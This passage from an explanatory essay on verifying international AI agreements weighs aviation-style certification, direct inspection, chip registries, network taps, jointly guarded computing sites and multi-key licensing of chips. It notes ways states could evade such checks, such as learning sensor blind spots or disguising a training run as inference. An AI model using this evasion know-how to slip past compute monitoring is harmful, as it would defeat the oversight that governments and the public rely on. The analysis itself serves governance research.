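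The proposal also covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a government could move a forbidden run to a military laboratory and keep its certificate.

### Problems with the aviation model

A certifier needs a common standard, and countries have not agreed on one for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the twenty address the same subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Seventeen define the models their rules cover. Fifteen of these use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical threshold. A certifier could confirm that most of these jurisdictions regulate AI but could not easily check them all against a limit of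 10^26 operations.

The United States has no national regulator with the necessary powers to certify, because its binding rules for frontier developers are state laws and the federal government has relied on a voluntary accord.

Trade bans are also harder to enforce for software than for planes, which have to land at an airport. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to work for AI. A trade ban would probably worry a small exporter much more than the United States or China, which have huge home markets.

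Governments' interests also differ between aviation and AI. A government does not want its own airliners to crash, so its aviation authority and foreign passengers have much the same interest in safety. A government trying to win an AI race may benefit from a hidden training run, and its regulator may be under pressure not to find it. Trager and colleagues themselves contrast the great powers' shared interests in aviation and nuclear power with their diverging interests in AI.

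*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways to govern AI models in use, gives some support for using different measures domestically and internationally. It rates licences, output filters and off-switches as more useful at home, where the law can impose them on each provider, and signed proof of test results as more useful between states. But most of its examples of cooperation involve friendly governments, such as the memorandum between the American and British AI safety institutes, so the ratings may not hold for rivals.

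### Inspecting companies directly

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its two main parties, the United States and China, each verify compliance independently rather than through an intermediary. The draft borrows from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each superpower used its own satellites and sensors and promised not to interfere with the other's.

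Foreign inspectors have no reason to protect the developer, but they see less than a domestic regulator does. Suppose the regulator would find a forbidden run 90% of the time, and foreign inspectors only 50% of the time. The regulator might shield the developer by keeping quiet. Let *s* be the chance that it would, and suppose an audit of the regulator would then expose the run 30% of the time. The chance that other states relying on the regulator learn of the run is 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s*.

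With these invented figures, the indirect route works better when *s* is below two thirds. If a company broke the rules on its own, *s* might be small. If the government itself had ordered the run, *s* would be close to 1 and the chance of exposure only about 30%. An agreement could therefore leave much of the checking of companies to regulators, but it would need direct checks on the states themselves.

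### The case for starting at home

Scher and Thiergart argue that early research would be useful even if no treaty followed, because many verification methods would work for both domestic and international rules. Avellar and Grunewald make a similar argument about export controls. Checking the location of exported chips would help the US enforce its existing law, and engineers would find out how the method fails before a treaty relied on it.

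Good records also take time to build. Negotiators who agree on a chip registry in 2030 will struggle to trace chips that changed hands in 2026. If developers commit cryptographically to their training records now, they can show them to a verifier later. They will also find it hard to tailor those records to a future treaty, because nobody yet knows its terms.

A government can practise being inspected. According to Milton, the UK ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A similar exercise in a data centre would show officials which rooms and records they could open to a rival, and it would also train inspectors.

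Customers may pay for some of the development of verification technology. Chip makers created confidential computing for commercial buyers, and Harack expects it to help regulators as well. A hospital might pay more for an AI service that can prove it does not keep patients' data, and an auditor could use the same hardware to check which model is running. Harack also thinks a single system could show compliance with company standards, domestic law and an international agreement, which would save developers money.

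Customers have little reason to pay for the search for undeclared work, so governments or donors would probably have to fund it. Most customers also trust the chip maker, so the market is unlikely to produce hardware for states that don't.

### Why tools built for companies may fail against states

A verification tool can work for years at a company that cooperates and still fail the first time an intelligence agency attacks it. A regulator that has used the tool for five years without finding a violation cannot tell from that record alone whether the companies complied or the tool missed their violations.

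The home state could also learn how to evade the tool. If American officials ran the same sensors in American data centres every day, they would learn which kinds of work the sensors missed and could use that to hide a forbidden run from China.

Early choices may be expensive to reverse. If regulators build their rules around signed reports from one company's chips, developers will buy millions of those chips, and a rival that does not trust the manufacturer will need another way to verify claims. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace AI chips that are not secure enough. Verification devices outside the chips would partly avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents its network design as useful for both national laws and treaties.

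These are reasons to test domestic tools against tougher opponents, but not to delay building them until there is a treaty. A regulator could publish the designs, invite outsiders to attack them and avoid depending on one supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nonetheless concludes that a domestic regulator and a treaty body need substantially different things from hardware.

### What would carry over to a treaty

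| Component | What a treaty would need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments | No change | Each side can do the calculation on its own computer |
| Sampling plans and software for rerunning work | Little change | Each side can inspect the methods and try them on its own models |
| Inspectors' technical skills | Little change | Reading a log or counting chips takes the same skill abroad |
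| Signed reports from chips | A different root of trust | The prover may control the chip maker |
| Chip registries and location servers | A different root of trust | The prover could falsify its own registry or the timing of signals |
| Network taps and power sensors | A different root of trust | A device that only one government has built could hide a spy tool or a false reading |
| Auditors' licences | A different root of trust | The prover's government could revoke the licence of an auditor who reported a violation |
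| A computer for testing secret models | A new, jointly guarded site | Neither state will send its best model to a computer the other controls |
| Protection for whistleblowers | New rights abroad | Domestic law cannot protect people from a government that ignores it |
| Searches for hidden sites | New inspection rights, and intelligence | A domestic search warrant has no force in another country |
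| Decisions and penalties | A new procedure | No court can force a great power to comply |

The top rows of the table are mainly methods and skills, which work regardless of who owns them. Further down, a device may give correct results but fail to convince the other side because of which government built it or holds its keys. The items in the last four rows need political agreement before engineers or lawyers can do much.

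A regulator could even rehearse the use of a jointly guarded site. Harack and colleagues suggest that a well-funded regulator could build a "neutral" computing centre at home and let industry and civil society groups verify it. Companies could then submit private data for a check without the regulator being able to read it. The groups would have roughly the role of a rival state under a treaty, though a trade association is much less able than a state to attack the site.

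Domestic laws that protect whistleblowers may help little abroad. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. The 2025 draft treaty notes that nothing in the nuclear safeguards system protects an informant from their own government, and suggests that countries may need to treat punishment for AI whistleblowing as a ground for asylum.

Some AI work remains hard to verify at either level. The verification scheme that Harack and colleagues describe does not cover models that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could send data out or bring it in through them. Many agents now use such tools. One of the methods in *Beyond Training*, cryptographically signing an agent's tool calls, could give a verifier a better record of those calls but would not show what the tool did afterwards.

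### Surveillance at home and abroad

A device that can show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also reveal what its customers are doing. A government could use a network tap to read a journalist's questions to a chatbot, or pass one company's methods to a favoured competitor. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

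One proposal would limit checks to very large computing projects. But a frontier developer's data centre serves millions of ordinary users, so a limit on size alone does not protect them. The equipment used for the checks would also need an information barrier like those designed for warhead inspections, and outsiders would have to confirm that it could not be used for anything else. A law could also forbid other uses, though a later government might change it.

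If states used location checks on each other, the checks could also help an enemy choose targets. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks based on signal delay as not invasive, but they are considering exported chips rather than chips owned by an army.

Harack and colleagues consider a speculative way around this, in which armed forces keep small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect each container, and the owner would then move it to a secret location while sensors reported any tampering. But the other side could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, note exactly when each container's sensors reacted, and calculate where the containers were. Shielding and less precise sensors would make the locations harder to calculate, but less precise sensors might also miss tampering.

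### Who can switch the chips off

Some designs would let a verifier control chips as well as observe them. The chips would run only with a digital licence that the owner has to renew. If the owner's government issued the licences, it could leave the agreement and keep using its chips, but a rival that issued them could switch off the owner's chips during a crisis. Harack and colleagues therefore also describe systems in which several parties hold keys and have to approve a licence together. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through the equipment.

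Suppose each party has a 5% chance per year of misusing its key or having it stolen. If one party can stop the chips alone, the annual risk of a wrongful shutdown is 5%. If any three of five parties have to agree, and their failures are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. The risk would be much higher if three of the five were close allies.

Requiring all five key holders to agree is not always safer. If the chips need a signed licence to keep running, any one key holder can stop them by refusing to sign. If the chips run until the key holders order a shutdown, any one of them can protect a violator by refusing to agree. Requiring only three of the five to agree avoids both problems, but a state would accept that rule only if it trusted at least some of the other key holders.

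The country hosting the neutral data centre could threaten to close it to win concessions, so Harack and colleagues suggest several sites in different countries. They also point out that states could keep some of their ordinary computing power at such sites. A state that left the agreement would lose access to those chips, which would give it a reason to stay.

An international certifier could become too powerful, since losing a certificate might cut a country off from the AI trade. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The leading states might not join otherwise, but countries without large AI industries would want enough votes to stop those states from using the certifier against competitors.

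### Pilots and public funding in 2026

Very few people work on tools for this purpose. Milton estimated in August 2026 that there were fewer than a dozen projects worldwide, with about 15 full-time engineers, and that less than £15 million had been spent on technical work aimed at international coordination. Renting the chips for one run of 10^26 operations would cost about ten times that amount, at $3 an hour per chip. Milton benefits if the field looks neglected, but the estimates are plausible for such a new subject.

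Milton's company, Amodo, is building a pilot in Sheffield that aims to verify inference, which means running a finished model. Milton asked the UK AI Security Institute to review the pilot, start its own verification team and offer early research grants. The earlier exchange between OpenMined, the institute and Anthropic also used methods that could serve both domestic and international checks, but the participants were cooperating.

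In October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, they will develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices and explore coordinated evaluations. If each country accepted the other's test results, that would be a small version of the indirect route. However, the two are close allies, and the announcement covers standards, information sharing and technical cooperation, not equipment for checking a rival.

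Milton also proposes that governments run joint experiments, modelled on one from 1988 in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For the Sheffield pilot, he suggests that the AI Security Institute try to disguise a training run as ordinary inference and see whether the equipment detects it.
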